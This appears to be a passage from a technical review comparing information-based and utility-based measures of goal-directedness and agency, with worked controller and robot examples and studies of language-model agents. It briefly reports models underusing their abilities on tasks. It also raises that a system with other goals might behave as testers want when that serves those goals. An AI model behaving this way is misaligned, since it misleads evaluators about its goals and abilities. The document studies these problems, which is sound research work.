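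Coupling also depends on when the intervention happens. For rule 45 in rule 2, it was 0.044 when the researchers intervened at the start and 0.015 when they waited 512 steps. For rule 30 in rule 18, the same delay raised it by 0.021. For rule 30 in rule 2, it hardly changed, even though the system's pattern became much more regular and a compressed record of it shrank by more than three-quarters. A system's apparent complexity is therefore a poor guide to how it responds to interventions. The length of the observation also matters, as it did for the food-hiding birds.

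### Whether the information serves the system

Information does have to flow through a system that responds successfully to unpredictable events. LuValle and colleagues prove this for a simple task. A challenge W is 0 or 1, and the system succeeds if its final response R matches it. The challenge reaches the response through a chain:

W → M → Q → R

M is the state of the sensor and memory, and Q is the action. If the response is wrong with probability ε, and ε is below one half, then each of the three links must carry at least

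1 − h(ε) bits

Someone who sees only the response can guess the challenge with an error rate of ε, which leaves at most h(ε) bits of uncertainty about it. The response therefore carries at least 1 − h(ε) bits about the challenge. Information about the challenge can't increase along the chain, so every link must carry at least that much.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The challenge is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the background conditions give no clue to it.
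- It can affect the response only through the chain.
- The noise in each link is independent, and no hidden common cause connects the links.
- No fixed response succeeds more than half the time.

Many ways of surviving don't meet these conditions. A tortoise's shell protects it on either side without information about where an attack will come from, and an animal can prepare for a predictable winter without sensing the cold. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the automaton scores, which average the effects of single flips in systems without a task.

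The converse of the theorem is false. LuValle and colleagues show this with two controllers whose sensor, memory and actuator make errors 10%, 5% and 10% of the time. The corrective controller acts on what its memory holds, and the inverting controller always does the opposite. Reversing an action doesn't change how much information it carries, so the three links carry 0.531, 0.714 and 0.531 bits in both controllers. Both therefore have a coupling of 0.714 × (0.531 + 0.531) = 0.758.

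The corrective controller succeeds when an even number of the three parts make an error:

success = ½ + ½ × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.788

The inverting controller succeeds in the remaining cases. The researchers also simulated both controllers, and a third that chose its actions by tossing a coin, on 100,000 challenges each.

| Controller | Coupling | Calculated success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|
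| Corrective | 0.758 | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| Inverting | 0.758 | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| Coin-tossing | 0 | 50% | 50.1% |

More reliable parts would widen the gap in success rates between the two controllers. Without errors, both would have the maximum coupling of 2, but one would always succeed and the other would always fail. Direction is zero for both, so a good controller doesn't need to influence its environment more than the environment influences it.

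A real system should be compared with something like the coin-tossing controller, which takes each action as often as the other controllers do, but with no connection to the challenge. LuValle and colleagues propose a similar experiment on organisms, which they have not carried out, comparing survival when a channel is intact with survival when it is disrupted. The experimenter would have to keep the inputs otherwise similar and make sure that the disruption didn't injure the organism or cut off something else it needs.

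### Why negative entropy can miss the difference

The result of such a comparison depends on the viability function. The following calculation is not in LuValle and colleagues' paper, but it follows from their numbers. Let the system's state be 0 when its response is right and 1 when it is wrong. The corrective controller is in the wrong state 21.2% of the time and the inverting controller 78.8% of the time. The entropy of this state is the same for both:

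h(0.212) = h(0.788) = 0.745 bits

Negative entropy, the viability function that Kolchinsky and Wolpert mostly use, is therefore −0.745 bits for both controllers. Fully scrambling the information about the challenge would make either controller right half the time, with an entropy of 1 bit. By this measure, the information is worth 1 − 0.745 = 0.255 bits to each controller, even though it causes the inverting one to fail. If viability is instead the probability of being in the right state, the information's value is +0.288 for the corrective controller and −0.288 for the inverting one.

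Negative entropy did detect harm in the agent that avoids food, because the dead state in that model had 100 bits of internal entropy. If being wrong likewise added 100 bits of entropy, the total would be about 21.9 bits (0.745 + 21.2) for the corrective controller and 79.5 bits for the inverting one. Negative entropy can therefore distinguish helpful from harmful information once mistakes have led to disorder. Before then, a controller that is reliably wrong scores as well as one that is reliably right, and both score better than one that acts at random.

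## Comparing information measures with utility-based measures of goal-directedness

The corrective and inverting controllers get identical information scores because none of those scores depends on what the controllers are for. The inverting controller counts as failing only once someone specifies which response is right. With utility-based measures, the analyst does this first by proposing a goal, then works out how a system pursuing that goal would behave and compares this with what the system does.

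### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a quantitative measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

The analyst chooses a decision variable A, the observation S on which the decision depends, and a utility function. Because a system can pursue a goal without being good at it, MEG uses a range of model policies, from random to perfect. For each level of utility, the model is the most random policy that achieves it, so the analyst assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. The models have the form

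π_β(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Z(s)

where Q(s, a) is the expected utility of action a after observation s, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0 the model acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more often. If there are several decisions, Q includes the value of later decisions made in the same way, along with a bonus for keeping them random. MEG is the accuracy of the best-fitting model compared with a random guess among m actions:

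MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/m)]

The average is over the system's actual behaviour, and the analyst adds up the result over all its decisions.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting model has β = ln 2, which gives the correct move a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The model assigns the mouse's moves an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so MEG is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

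If the analyst doesn't know the utility function, MEG can be defined as the highest score among a family of candidate functions. For the mouse, every utility function that depends only on the cheese amounts to wanting it, avoiding it or not caring. The analyst also needs a causal model of the environment, or the ability to run other policies in it, because recordings of the system alone are not enough.

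MEG doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. A mouse that moves away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 nats, with β = −ln 2. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility by any nonzero number, including −1, leaves MEG unchanged. They point out this limitation in a footnote and suggest making the score negative when the system does worse than random, but they kept the unsigned version for simplicity.

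The model policy is almost the same as the trade-off policy for relevant information, except that the trade-off policy also includes the agent's overall habits, p(a). When the best-fitting model matches the behaviour exactly, MEG in bits splits into two parts:

MEG = I(S; A) + [log₂ m − H(A)]

The first part is the information the agent uses about its situation, and the second is its general preference for some actions over others. All of the mouse's 0.28 bits are information. The corridor walker that always goes right uses no information, and its preference accounts for 1 bit per move. A high MEG therefore doesn't show that a system is responding to its situation.

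In a test on a small grid with a cliff along one edge, MEG for the best policy was 37.8 when the goal was a single square. It fell to 21.4 and 16.8 as the goal grew to two and three squares, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Many policies do well when a goal is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for it. MEG also depends strongly on the assumed pattern of mistakes. A policy that departed from the best one at random, with the probability set to 0.1, scored only 2.4 for the grid's own reward, but 26.1 for a utility function fitted to its behaviour. This is probably because the model policies make few mistakes where a mistake would greatly reduce utility, whereas this policy was as likely to make one next to the cliff as anywhere else.

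### Tests for whether a system is an agent

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation. A device is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent is a goal with some rate of mistakes. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the average probability of the behaviour over all the goals the observer considers, and M_d is the same for devices. A falling stone is easier to explain as a device, because wanting to reach the ground wouldn't explain why its path is a parabola. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is easier to explain as an agent. Its full description is a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short. Orseau and colleagues treat a thermostat as a borderline case because both descriptions are equally simple.

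A two-action version of their formulas shows how much the result depends on which devices the observer considers. Suppose a thermostat responds correctly to 50 cold readings and 50 warm ones. If all error rates are equally likely beforehand, the goal of keeping the room near its setting gives this record a probability of 1/101. Their device model learns the response to each reading separately, so it gives the record a probability of 1/51 × 1/51, or 1/2,601. The probability that the thermostat is an agent is then 96%. If the observer's only device is instead "heat when cold", with a single error rate, that probability is 50%.

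For the walker that always goes right, the situation never changes, so both explanations give 1/101 and the probability stays at 50% however long the observer watches. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) similarly object that a goal cannot shorten the description of behaviour that already takes only a few words to describe. They also object that the test considers only what a system actually does. A rock that blocks a pipe, for example, may be perfect for stopping the water only because it happens to be the right size.

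"Discovering Agents" proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In its example, a mouse on slippery ice chooses between two squares, and the cheese is in the right-hand one 90% of the time. The experimenter lowers this to 10% and gives the mouse a chance to learn about the change. If the mouse then changes its choice, it counts as an agent. A rock that happens to be the best size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe does not, because it would not change its size if the pipe were wider.

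The result of the test for agency depends on whether the system includes the process that made it. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a policy trained by trial and error usually fails the test once training has stopped, while the training process passes.

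MacDermott and colleagues criticise this test for giving only a yes-or-no answer and for requiring the analyst to label some variables as mechanisms, the rules that determine how other variables behave. The same causal model can count as containing an agent or not, depending on these labels. They concede that the causal test may avoid a weakness of MEG. A goal that predicts behaviour in familiar conditions may not predict it in others, and changing the environment could reveal this.

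### Goal-directedness in language models

MEG is hard to apply to a language model because someone has to choose which outcome to test as the model's possible target. The model's own text is a poor choice because, if the family of utility functions is broad enough, any deterministic system gets the maximum score with respect to its own outputs. The target has to be something the text affects, such as whether a program runs or a customer gets a refund.

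Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, avoid this difficulty by giving the model a goal and measuring how fully it uses its abilities to achieve it:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model could measure them only imprecisely. Two randomly chosen blocks make a tower 15 cm tall on average. A model that measures well enough to average 17 cm but builds towers averaging 16 cm scores 0.5. The researchers estimated each model's ability by testing it on the parts of the task separately.

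They tested eight models in spring 2025, and most did not use their abilities fully. All the models measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower. Encouragement in the prompt helped, but performance stayed well below what the models' abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something more general than skill at one of them.

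Unlike MEG, this score can be negative. If we treat the corrective controller's 78.8% success rate as the best possible with such unreliable parts, it scores 1 and the inverting controller scores −1. However, the method assumes that a model does its best on the separate parts of the task. If the model doesn't, the method underestimates its ability and gives it too high a score. Everitt and colleagues also point out that the score covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short may stop measuring because it is following that goal instead.

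In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour and internal states together. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids towards a goal square. It made more mistakes on larger grids and those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

However, a useless key did affect the model's behaviour. When the grid had a key but no door to unlock, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In another test, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. If we treat this as a single choice between two routes, MEG for the goal of getting the key is about 0.09 bits. The score is positive even though getting the key did not help with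 the task. The model may have collected it because keys are usually useful in games.

The researchers also trained small classifiers on the model's internal states and used them to recover a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Such a map can help distinguish a model that isn't pursuing the goal from one that is mistaken about where the goal is, when behaviour alone may not. Arghal and colleagues raise another problem for purely behavioural measures, which is that a system with other goals might behave as its testers want when doing so serves those goals.

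### Whether viability is less arbitrary than utility

Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that a viability function is less arbitrary than a utility function, even though the scientist chooses both. Viability applies to every physical system, and an agent that acts over time almost always has to keep existing to achieve its other goals. A good viability function should therefore capture something nearly all utility functions have in common.

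The argument from generality is weak. Temperature is also defined for rocks, people and cities, but this doesn't make it a goal. Negative entropy, the most widely applicable viability function, can't distinguish the corrective controller from the inverting one. The probability of being in a viable state can, but it is an expected utility, where each viable state has a utility of 1 and every other state has a utility of 0. An analyst could use this utility function to calculate MEG.

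The argument that existence serves almost any goal is stronger, but it has exceptions. Suppose a robot has to close a leaking valve behind one of two doors. It knows which door, but the heat there will destroy it. The robot always closes the valve and never survives. If we scramble its information about the door, it closes the valve half the time and survives the other half. With survival as the viability function, the value of its information is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Both the robot and the agent that avoids food have correct information, but only the robot achieves its goal every time.

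Changing the timescale doesn't make the information's value positive. Before the robot opens a door, it survives with or without the information, so the value is zero, and afterwards the value is negative. But if the leak would destroy the factory, the value becomes +0.5 when we redraw the boundary to include both the robot and the factory, and count this system as surviving as long as the factory does. Similarly, a honeybee that dies after stinging an intruder may be protecting its colony. However, an analyst who includes the factory because the robot is trying to save it has used the robot's goal to draw the boundary.

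Knowing that an agent must survive to achieve its goal may reveal little about what the goal is. It would reveal more under the condition in a theorem by MacDermott and colleagues, which shows that if an agent's decisions can affect a target only through an intermediate variable, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the target. For example, a beacon that automatically sends a signal at midnight only has to stay on until then, so staying on is the intermediate variable. Most goals don't meet this condition, because the agent has to do more than survive. A doctor and a burglar both need to stay alive, so a measure based on survival doesn't capture how their goals differ.

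As Bartlett noted, it is unclear what survival would mean for a neural network. A language model's weights remain on a disk whether its answers are good or bad. If survival were defined as staying in service, a company's goals would again determine the score, because companies withdraw models that they judge to perform badly.

Viability is therefore a reasonable starting point for bacteria and other organisms whose goals are unknown, particularly over periods when their main task is to stay alive. It is a poor starting point for machines built for purposes other than survival.

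### Six cases compared

The table applies both approaches to six cases. The rock lies in one of two places and stays there. The thermostat always responds correctly to a room that is too cold half the time and too warm the other half. The walker, the inverting controller and the robot are as described earlier. The language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser.

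For conditional autonomy (Aut), each system's state is its latest output or, for the rock, its position. The information used is what can be learned about the environment from the output. The value of information is the change in the probability of survival or, for the controller, of a correct response. The agent-or-device column gives the probability, after 100 actions, that the system is an agent, calculated with the two-action formulas. In each cell, (c) marks a result calculated or proved from the set-up, and (a) marks one based on argument.

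| Case | Aut | Information used | Value of information | MEG | Agent or device | Adapts to changed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 bit (c) | 0 (c) | About 0 (a) | 0 (c) | Device (a) | No (a) |
| Thermostat | 0 (c) | 1 bit (c) | About 0 (a) | 1 bit (c) | 96% (c) | Only with its designers (a) |
| Always-right walker | 0 (c) | 0 (c) | 0 (c) | 1 bit per move (c) | 50% (c) | No (a) |
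| Inverting controller | 0 (c) | 0.255 bits (c) | −0.288 (c) | 0.255 bits (c) | 83% (c) | No (a) |
| Self-sacrificing robot | 0 (c) | 1 bit (c) | −0.5 (c) | 1 bit (c) | 96% (c) | Depends on its design (a) |
| Language-model agent | Depends on the boundary (a) | Depends on the task (a) | Undefined until someone defines its existence (a) | Maximum for its own text (c) | Agent (a) | Probably, if told (a) |

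The rock is the only system with a definite positive score for conditional autonomy, and the only one with an MEG of zero. It keeps its own state, but it has only one possible action, so assuming a goal doesn't help predict what it does. If an analyst instead modeled a rock in a pipe as having two options, blocking the pipe or not blocking it, a rock that always blocked it would score one bit for the goal of stopping the water. Utility-based scores therefore also depend on how the analyst describes the system.

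The thermostat, the walker and the robot all get 1 bit of MEG per decision, but only the walker could reach its goal without any information. The value of information distinguishes the thermostat from the robot, because the robot's information leads to its destruction, while the thermostat's barely affects how long it lasts.

The inverting and corrective controllers have the same MEG and the same 83%. With two actions, an agent that nearly always makes mistakes is no less likely under the formulas than one that rarely does. Signed MEG would be −0.255 bits for the inverting controller and +0.255 bits for the corrective one.

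The robot also shows why changing the environment matters. Its MEG for closing the valve is 1 bit, but so is its MEG for survival, because it always takes the action that destroys it. With the sign correction, survival scores −1. But closing the valve and destroying itself are still both possible goals, and they predict the same behaviour. If an experimenter moves the heat to the other door and tells the robot, a robot that wants the valve closed will still go to the valve, while one that wants to be destroyed will follow the heat.

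Most entries for the language-model agent rest on argument. Its next output depends on the text so far, including its own earlier outputs. Aut is zero if all of this text counts as environment, but can be positive if the analyst counts the model's own outputs as its memory. The causal test is also hard to settle. The model's weights are frozen, like those of any trained policy, but if someone tells it that two buttons have swapped functions, it can change its behavior within the same conversation. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because people adapt when told of such changes.

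### What each approach contributes

MEG does not measure how much information about its position the corridor walker needs to use. The walker has the same goal, route and MEG (1 bit per move) whether its controls are normal or swapped in two cells, but it needs to use information about its position only when they are swapped.

Information measures describe how much a system determines its own states, how much it depends on its environment, and how much information its behaviour requires. Utility-based measures also specify what the goal is and, if they are signed, whether the system moves towards or away from it. To predict what a system will do in a new situation, an analyst most needs to know its goal. Someone trying to disable a system or build a cheaper one may learn more from the information it depends on.

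Relevant information already combines the two approaches, as does Harwood and colleagues' theorem about optimal policies. They also cite an earlier theorem in which the goal is to lower entropy, as in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's main viability function. In that theorem, the amount of information a controller has about its environment limits how much entropy the controller can remove in a single step.

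*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about an agent that chooses a new policy whenever it learns that part of its environment has been changed. If the agent does nearly as well as possible after every such change, then for almost all environments of a suitable kind, its policies determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The approximation becomes exact as the agent's losses fall to zero. These policies reveal much more than Harwood and colleagues' observer learns from one optimal policy in one environment, but the theorem requires the agent to succeed in many altered environments. The always-right walker doesn't meet this requirement, because it would fail if someone reversed its controls.

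MacDermott and colleagues hope to combine behavioural and internal evidence by testing utility functions that depend on a neural network's hidden states, but they had not yet done this in 2024.

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) makes information measures part of an agent's goal. It defines an ideal agent's objective as a weighted sum of curiosity, empowerment and a term for any other goals. A system's agency then depends on how close its reward function is to this ideal, after standardisation removes differences that don't affect behaviour. Kapelko acknowledges that the definition has weak formal foundations, and the paper reports no experiments. It also describes curiosity both as reducing prediction errors and as a reward for them, two definitions that would lead to different behaviour.

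The larger problem is that the ideal assumes what an agent should want. The robot that closes the valve gives up all its future options, so its objective would presumably be far from one that rewards empowerment. Even though this robot knows what it has to do and does it every time, it would count as less of an agent than a robot that stayed outside and kept its options open.
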